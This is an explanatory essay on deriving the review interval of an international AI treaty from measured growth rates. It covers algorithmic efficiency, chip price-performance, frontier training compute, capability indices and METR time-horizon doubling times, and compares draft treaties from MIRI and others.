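# Setting the review interval of an AI treaty from measured rates of AI progress

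## What a review interval does, and why growth rates are proposed for setting it

A treaty's review interval is the time between one scheduled review and the next, measured from data cut-off to data cut-off. The data cut-off is the date after which a review takes in no new evidence. Many arms control treaties schedule such reviews, as do most of the treaties researchers have drafted to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI changes faster than warheads or poison gas, so an interval that suits an older treaty may not suit an AI treaty. One way to choose a better interval would be to calculate it from measured rates of AI progress. No AI treaty in force sets its interval this way, so the evidence on the idea comes largely from drafts and related research.

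*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most regulate models above a compute threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, counted as floating-point operations (FLOP), that specialised chips run to make a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or a ban. Domestic rules have also used these thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Biden administration executive order set one at 10²⁶.

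### Reviewing, amending and updating

An amendment to a treaty's main text usually needs the consent of most or all parties. The parties can more easily change a technical annex, which holds numbers and lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly sets lower requirements for administrative and technical changes than for amendments.

A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which the parties examine whether the treaty still serves its purpose. The conference does not itself change the treaty's text, but the parties may agree on a proposal to amend it, or only on how to interpret it. Even an agreed interpretation can matter a lot. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have never amended it and have instead adapted it through consensus agreements at review conferences, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the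 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their paper contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far beyond human ability.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Lowering that limit takes an amendment if the number is in the main text, but only a simpler vote or a decision by a technical body if it is in an annex. At the review conference, the parties ask whether 10²⁴ is still the right number and whether counting FLOP still makes sense.

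### Why a limit written in FLOP goes out of date

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but they note that no one can confidently predict this before training, whereas floating-point operations (FLOP) are fairly easy to define and count. FLOP therefore stand in for capability, but the capability that a given number of FLOP produces keeps changing.

Algorithmic progress is the main reason a fixed compute limit permits stronger models over time. As methods improve, reaching a given capability takes less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that this compute has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slow rate, a developer who stays just inside the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP can, after one year, build a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. At the fast rate the figure is 6 × 10²⁵ (own calculation). The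 ban then permits a much stronger model than the parties had in mind when they wrote it, even if everyone has complied.

A second problem, according to Barnett, is that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, small unmonitored clusters of chips become large enough to train one. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secret training impractical. A threefold improvement in training methods would cut the time needed for the same capability to eight months, and a sixtyfold improvement would cut it to twelve days (own calculation). The draft also restricts research into better training methods to slow such improvements, although Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may still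 occur.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that gains in algorithmic efficiency set only the upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. The parties care about risk, which also depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on how well society adapts. Regulators may also learn that models they had caught as a precaution are harmless, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. Sastry and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that controls can become too strict over time as well as too loose. In either case the threshold goes out of date, but it is uncertain whether it will need to rise or fall, and how fast.

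Speed is easiest to work with as a doubling time (D), the time a growing quantity takes to double. If D is six months, the quantity is 2 times its starting value after six months, 4 times after a year and 8 times after eighteen months. With this doubling time, parties that will tolerate at most a fourfold change in the quantity they measure need a new rule in force within a year. If D is three months, they need it within six months.

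Drift is how far the measured quantity has moved since the data on which the current rule was based. The tolerance factor (k) is the largest drift the parties will accept before the rule changes, which is 4 in the example. The decision lag (L) is the time from a review's data cut-off until the resulting change is in force, and the parties have to fit it inside the year as well.

### The intervals in the drafts

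Despite this, the people who draft AI treaties don't use a growth rate to work out the number of months between reviews.

The earlier of the two main drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), sets two thresholds. States prohibit AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above the Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP. Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva to review the Moratorium Threshold one year after the treaty enters into force, and then "at an interval at least once per year". The same article justifies these reviews on the grounds that the thresholds are imperfect proxies and that dangerous AI "will require fewer computing resources over time" because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new ways of prompting a model. Article X adds a yearly conference to discuss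 the operation of the whole treaty and consider changes to both thresholds.

So the draft gives the right kind of reason for a short interval, but it doesn't derive the interval's length from that reason. Miotti and Wasil don't say how fast the required compute falls or how much drift they would tolerate, and the argument in Article III would support six months or two years just as well. The phrase "at least" allows more frequent meetings, but the article doesn't specify when the parties should hold them.

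The MIRI draft sets a slower schedule. Article XIV provides for a review conference three years after entry into force and every three years after that, to check that the purposes of the agreement "are being realized". In the accompanying notes, Scher and colleagues say they chose a shorter period than the five years used for the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention because AI has been prone to rapid shifts. They add that the period "may need to be further shortened".

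This approach starts from a precedent and shortens it to allow for faster change. The same draft does this with a much shorter deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and Scher and colleagues cut this to five because digital developments spread quickly, adding that even five may be too many. They do not say in either case how large the reduction should be.

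Neither interval comes from a growth rate, which is odd because growth estimates were available. Barnett, who cites a range of 3- to 60-fold per year, also co-wrote the MIRI draft. If progress continued unchecked at those rates, the compute needed for a given capability would fall over three years by a factor of 27 at the slow end and 216,000 at the fast end (own calculation). An unchanged FLOP limit would then in effect be a different rule, because it would allow much greater capability. However, the MIRI draft restricts the research that drives these gains and has a separate fast procedure for changing thresholds, so its three-yearly conference does not have the same role as the yearly one that Miotti and Wasil propose. The difference between one year and three is therefore smaller than it looks.

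Other proposals don't calculate the interval either. Scholefield and colleagues report that treaty proposals commonly call for periodic revision of thresholds, because better algorithms reduce the compute a given model needs. Their examples range from once a year, in the draft by Miotti and Wasil, to "every couple of months", from Heim and Koessler. They also mention laws and bills that leave revision to an official body. Their own recommended treaty similarly would have national AI safety institutes specify and revise the threshold, and it gives no interval.

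Heim and Koessler proposed examining every couple of months whether the threshold needs updating. They were writing about the American executive order, under which a single cabinet secretary could update the numbers. Scholefield and colleagues report the proposal as a call to revise the threshold that often, which is much more demanding. Heim and Koessler come closest to the idea of a calculated interval, because they link the frequency of examinations to a growth rate. They say examinations might have to become more frequent if algorithms or the price of compute improve faster, but they give no formula.

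Other proposals range more widely. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review compute controls at least every year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on safeguards built into AI chips, would have states "continuously" renegotiate the thresholds that decide which chips need them, because nothing would physically stop a country with its own chip industry from ignoring an outdated threshold. Continuous negotiation may be realistic between a few governments that already talk constantly, but it doesn't set an interval, and a treaty with dozens of parties could hardly schedule it.

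Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, provides the one case of a treaty period derived from a measurement, which is the notice a state should give before it withdraws. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need time to react. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, and he acknowledges that the figure would have to change if construction became faster. The scenario is debatable, but readers can check each step from the measurement to the clause. He gives no such derivation for the five-year term of the agreement itself, which can be extended by two years.

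### The argument, step by step

A calculated review interval would do for reviews what Finke does for withdrawal. The argument for it is short:

1. A treaty rule written in FLOP, or as a list of dangerous capabilities, loses validity as AI capability grows.
2. The growth can be measured.
3. The parties can say how much loss of validity they accept.
4. Therefore the parties can calculate the review interval.

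The first premise has broad support among the people who write these drafts, though Heim and Koessler caution that capability is only part of risk. The second looks shakier because the published estimates differ by a factor of twenty. On the third, neither main draft states a tolerance. Scher and colleagues come close when they set their ban slightly below the compute of recent leading models, partly as "a buffer against algorithmic progress", but they don't say how much progress the buffer should absorb.

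Three objections will need answers, and they strike at different points.

The burden of holding reviews is a problem for premise 3. Conferences take months to prepare, and they give people a date to organise around. Finke makes the second point about treaties with a fixed expiry date, where those with a stake in the outcome can aim their lobbying at the renewal decision. A review that might loosen a threshold seems open to the same pressure. Parties that find meetings burdensome will accept more drift to hold fewer of them. Their tolerance for drift would then depend on the burden of meeting as well as the danger of an outdated rule, so they could not determine it from the technology alone.

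The objection from uncertain forecasts is aimed at premise 2, because a growth rate measured in the past may not hold over the coming interval. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty with a related proposal, under which an AI company's safety duties would depend on how fast AI has recently been improving. Each new model's gains were made before that model could help with AI research, so the next stretch of progress may well be faster than the last. The paper treats this as tolerable for a minimum standard that every company should be able to accept. It is less tolerable for a review date, because if growth speeds up after the parties have fixed the date, they will meet too late.

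Sudden jumps cast doubt on premise 1, or at least on the assumption behind it that a rule loses validity gradually, reaching a tolerable loss some time before an excessive one. Barnett describes the possibility that a new and far more compute-efficient way of building AI could make the whole approach of training thresholds obsolete. A rule might then hold up well for two years and fail within weeks, and the parties could not have predicted the date from the average growth rate over those two years.

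## Choosing the growth rate that matches the treaty's rule

AI progress has several growth rates, because the compute behind the largest models, the efficiency of training methods, the price of chips and the scores on tests change at different speeds. Each trend makes a different kind of treaty rule out of date, so the parties have to know what their rule is for before they can pick a growth rate to set its review interval.

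The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, mixed up two purposes in a single compute threshold. CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* would have governments treat models trained on 10²⁵ FLOP or more as high-risk. In an opening note, CFG says governments should raise this threshold once models at that level turn out to be safe, to keep the rules focused on the frontier. Later, CFG wants the same threshold "adjusted downwards periodically" as algorithms and hardware improve. A rule meant to watch only the newest and least understood models needs a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, while a rule meant to control a known level of capability needs one that falls as training becomes more efficient.

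| Kind of rule | What makes it go out of date | Quantity to measure | Usual revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Better training methods; capability added after training or at run time | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Lower the limit |
| Hardware definition, such as the cluster size that brings monitoring | Faster and cheaper chips; larger clusters | Chip performance per dollar; computing power of clusters | Depends on the units |
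| List of dangerous capabilities or required tests | New capabilities; tests on which models already score near the maximum | Capability scores; time until a test reaches its ceiling | Add capabilities, replace tests |
| Duty to report frontier models | Growth in the largest training runs | Compute used in those runs | Raise the threshold |

Most published rates are yearly growth factors. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the number of doublings per year. Growth of 3 times a year is 1.58 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 7.6 months. Growth of 6 times a year gives 4.6 months, and 16 times gives 3.0 months (own calculation).

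### Limits on training compute

If a treaty limits compute, its review interval should be based on the rate of algorithmic progress, usually given as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Better data also reduces the compute needed, so *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress".

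Researchers estimate the rate in two ways. They can pick a capability level, find the least compute anyone had used to reach it at each date, and fit a line through those points. Or they can fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time. Both methods require each model's training compute, which is often not public, and a test that stays useful for years, which is rare.

The best-known figure, 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year (own calculation). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times and attributes it to a 2024 study,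 so it is probably repeating the same interval rather than confirming it. Epoch AI lists a much wider interval, 1.5 to 64 times, based on updated data. The estimate is also out of date. It covers only pre-training, the first main stage of training, and stops before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and the equation C = a ln F + b, where C is a model's capability score, F is its training FLOP, a is how much capability rises with ln F, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate a, they needed models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three generations of Llama models, with four models in each. The average value of a was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute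 needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Estimates of this factor range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about a. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, by the lead author of the MIRI draft treaty (Scher, 2025), estimates a separate rate of progress for each capability level by fitting lines to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The median was 16 times a year and a weighted average was 57, but individual rates ranged from 2 to about 30,000. A critic in the comments took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which had used a lot of compute for their ability. Scher reran the numbers without those two models and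 still got a median of 16, with an average of 44. The critic withdrew the objection about the two models but still doubted the method, and agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Experiments give lower numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. They expect this to be too low for large models, because some improvements help only at scale and the experiments left out others, such as synthetic data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations and extrapolated the results to larger models, estimating that efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year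 from 2012 to 2023.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range | Doubling time of efficiency (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | – | 11 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 7.6 months |
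| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 | 2–50 | 3.6 months |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 | 3.0–2.0 months |

These six measurements are not all independent, because Anson Ho led the 2024 and 2025 studies and also wrote the Epoch AI post. In the post, he warns that his best guess might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning".

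The estimates also measure different things, which matters more for a treaty than which one is most accurate. Scher's figure measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls for everyone else once someone has reached it with a lot of compute. Those who follow can train on the larger model's output, a technique known as distillation. This is the right rate for a treaty meant to keep existing capabilities from spreading, but it is probably too fast for one meant to stop anyone from reaching new ones. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a 10²⁵ FLOP model go beyond them. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, so their rate of 6 times a year is a better match for a ban on advancing the frontier.

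The MIRI draft needs both rates because its compute limit is below what some existing models used. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. The catch-up rate indicates how soon a developer who obeys the ban could match those models, and the slower rate applies to more capable ones.

A compute limit may slow the efficiency gains that erode it. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, the type behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated a gain of 352 times at 2023 compute budgets. If they are right, much of the measured progress came from running a couple of inventions at increasing scale, and it would slow if a treaty stopped the scaling. Rates measured before the treaty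 would then be too high for the period after it takes effect.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls it heroic to extrapolate from there to 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that more easily. Patel and Han attribute a 12-fold gain to data between 2019 and 2025, against 3.7-fold to model design. Developers could go on improving data under a compute cap, and a research ban that covered only algorithms would not stop them.

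The measured rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on the baseline, the older method that new models are compared with. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. A treaty body that reports a rate of algorithmic progress therefore has to name its baseline.

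Developers can also add capability after the main training run. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual techniques of this kind usually improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30, and that early reasoning models made gains equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute on some science and mathematics tests. A developer who stops at 10²⁴ FLOP and then applies a tenfold technique has, in effect, a 10²⁵ model (own calculation). These are one-off gains, and there is too little public data on the compute involved to fit a yearly rate. Some of the techniques also require more compute each time someone uses the model. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds should count the compute used after pre-training and at run time. If a treaty doesn't count that compute, its parties have to watch for these gains separately.

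The falling price of using AI can't substitute for the missing rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but these falls also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing and the practice of spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

### Hardware definitions

How quickly a hardware rule goes out of date depends on its units. If a treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 chips of any type, every new chip generation raises the computing power an exempt cluster can have. The MIRI draft avoids this by setting its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the power of an H100 counts as two.

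A cluster just below the treaty's limit still gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year since 2023, which doubles it every 1.7 years. At that rate, the cluster's price halves in 1.7 years, and someone who wants to evade the treaty can buy twice as many for the same money. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

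The time an exempt cluster needs to train a dangerous model depends on algorithmic progress as well as chip prices. Chip prices alone would justify a fairly long review interval. Each year, however, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 and training methods become 6 times as efficient, so a dollar buys about 9 times as much effective training, which is a doubling time of 3.8 months (own calculation). Most of that growth comes from the methods, and a review of the cluster limit that covered only hardware would miss it.

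The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown faster, according to Epoch AI. It has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This is the right trend for estimating how much equipment inspectors will have to find and monitor, which is a separate question. The power of the largest sites seems to be growing at a similar pace. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If that happens on time, the largest site will have grown by about 2.2 times a year (own calculation), but two data centres are too few to establish a trend.

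### Lists of capabilities and required tests

A treaty that lists dangerous capabilities goes out of date as models gain capabilities that aren't on the list. The broadest measure of this progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Ho and colleagues developed the method and fitted it to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

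The statistical model gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. As C rises above D, the predicted score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on the benchmark. A computer searches for the values of C, D and steepness that best fit all the results together. Two AI models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

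According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The 14 points can't be turned into a doubling time, because the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 1.7 times as high. If they had put the zero one unit higher, the same models would score 0.60 and 1.65, and GPT-5's score would be 2.75 times GPT-4's (own calculation).

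The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units in both cases, so the parties can express their tolerance as a gap. They might, for example, accept half that gap. Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in the 2025 study, so they would cover that distance in a little under a year (own calculation). Ho and colleagues derive a doubling time only by mapping their scale onto the length of the tasks that models can complete, so it is a doubling time for task length.

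An average can also hide progress in the specific skill a treaty is meant to control. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. For a capability the treaty lists, such as cyberattacks, a narrower measure is safer, and Epoch AI now publishes a separate cyber index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trails the closed models by 6 to 7 months on this index. Rules that rely on a few companies to control a dangerous cyber capability could therefore fail about half a year after the capability first appears.

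Required tests become outdated sooner than the list itself. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months. A test then becomes useless because the S-shaped curve relating capability to score flattens, so further gains in capability barely raise the score. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, a year of progress at 0.55 units would raise one model's score from 50% to 63%, and another's from 93% to only 96% (own calculation). Capability grows by the same amount in both cases, but the second result could easily be mistaken for a slowdown.

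The loss is worse for a safety test. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer provide evidence that any of them is safe. The parties should therefore plan to replace a test when leading models approach its maximum score, which may happen long before the list of capabilities needs to change.

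### Duties to report frontier models

For rules meant to catch only the few most advanced models, for instance by requiring developers to tell a treaty body about them, the right trend is the growth of the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This gives a doubling time of 5.2 months, or between 4.6 and 6.0 months across the interval (own calculation). This range is much narrower than any of the broad estimates of algorithmic progress, because compute is easier to measure than efficiency. But the estimate depends on public announcements, and companies don't always reveal how much compute they used.

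The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover models trained with at least a fifth of that compute. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year and the threshold doesn't change, it will cover models trained with as little as 1/25 of the largest run's compute (own calculation), including many that are no longer near the frontier.

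It is harder to estimate how many extra reports this produces. To project the number of models, Epoch AI has to assume how much developers will invest in the largest run, how many models they will release and how many of those will be close to the largest. It also counts only notable models, and for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projection. A treaty body worried about its workload would do better to count the reports it receives than to rely on the growth of compute.

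The fivefold trend may not last. Part of it came from training runs growing about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not use more chips to compensate, growth would drop to about 3.6 times a year, with a doubling time of 6.5 months (own calculation).

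### A doubling is not a doubling of danger

Twice the compute does not mean twice the risk, so the parties cannot read their tolerance directly off the growth rate of compute. Even capability does not grow in proportion to compute. Under the equation from Ho and colleagues, doubling a model's training compute adds about 0.12 units to its capability score, a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whether the model started at 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP (own calculation).

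Danger may follow a different pattern. A small gain in capability could add a lot of danger if it lets a model complete the one step at which amateur weapon-makers used to fail, while a much larger gain in mathematics might add none. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and they set their limits low for that reason. The parties therefore have to judge separately how much danger a tolerance factor of 4 would add. It won't necessarily be four times as much, because it depends on how close current models are to something harmful.

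### A compute limit timed by the wrong trend

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and its parties will tolerate a fourfold drift. The review interval should be set from the rate of algorithmic progress, not the growth of AI compute. At 6 times a year, algorithmic progress reaches fourfold in 9.3 months. Using the growth of AI compute, 5 times a year, would give 10.3 months (own calculations).

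The two answers are only a month apart, so people may not notice the mistake. But they are close only by coincidence. The correct answer would be 15 months with the older estimate of threefold growth a year, and 6 months with Scher's median of 16-fold growth.

The mistake becomes serious once the treaty is in force. If everyone complies, no training run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest runs stop growing. An official who repeats the calculation at a later review will find a growth rate of zero and conclude that the limit never needs another review. Meanwhile, training methods may still be improving, which would keep weakening the ban.

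Using the wrong trend would also move the threshold in the wrong direction. To keep pace with the frontier, the parties would raise the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a year. To keep the same capability out of reach while methods improve sixfold, they would lower it to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 30 (own calculation).

Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods, can mislead in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a figure it describes as conservative. That rate is a reasonable guide to how fast capabilities grow when nothing restricts training. If a treaty caps training compute, however, better hardware and higher spending can't make a lawful training run larger than the cap,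 so only the algorithmic part belongs in the calculation.

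## Measuring the growth rate and its error

The best worked example of measuring the rate of AI progress is the work on time horizons by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This measure suits a treaty that lists dangerous capabilities better than one that caps training compute, but anyone who measures algorithmic progress faces similar choices about tests, starting dates and error. METR has released much of its data and other people have reanalysed it, so the effect of each choice is unusually easy to see.

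### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trades on past data run much faster.
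2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks they had no human timings and estimated the length themselves.
3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
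5. They plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. When a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%.

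Step 5 works because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which is 1.76 doublings a year (own calculation). The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours or do every shorter task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current figures, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

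Kwa and colleagues also read each curve at 80% success. The 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at practically the same rate, every 204 days. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80% would, on the same curve, still complete one in five tasks that take people 500 minutes (own calculation). An attacker who can attempt a break-in repeatedly might be satisfied with that success rate, while one with a single attempt would care more about the 80% horizon. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the parties get the same review interval from either one.

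### How the starting year changes the answer

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, and compared the doubling times measured on it with those from the original set. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Original suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
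| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

With a doubling time of 196.5 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, and with one of 88.6 days it grows 17-fold (own calculation). Both doubling times come from the same release and differ because one fit includes more older models. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group) and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, close to the fit since 2023.

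Two models are too few to set a review interval, because the error in one model's horizon can greatly change the estimated doubling time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, a doubling every 6.3 months. It also lists 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every 3 months. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be eight months, and at 66 hours it would be about six weeks (own calculations).

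A line through many models is steadier, but its slope still depends on where it starts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Forecasts based on the longer run can quickly prove wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes how she predicted the best horizon at the end of 2026. She started from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated 12 hours, apparently covering more than half of the doublings she had predicted for the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy, as Lee points out, so it didn't prove that the trend had changed,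 but it did show how little warning a treaty body might get.

A window that starts in 2019 includes the years before reasoning models, so it may describe a kind of progress that has ended. Starting in 2024 leaves so few models that one unusual release can change the slope of the fitted line. No start date is neutral, and the parties will know how each one affects the review interval. Those who want fewer reviews will argue on statistical grounds for starting in 2019.

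METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from the company. It concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If that is right, even a window that starts in 2024 averages two different rates, which makes the window harder to choose. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one step up. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

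A treaty body that measures only released models could therefore detect an acceleration late. Access to unreleased models would help, but METR had access and still could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. Treaty parties are unlikely to shorten a review interval based on data they can't see.

### What a new set of tasks changed

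Time Horizon 1.1 also shows that changing the test tasks can change the measured growth rate, even when the models stay the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

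METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and attributes this to updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time is within the old 95% interval, but METR warns that this isn't very reassuring. The interval allows for an entirely new sample of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks, so the results should have been closer.

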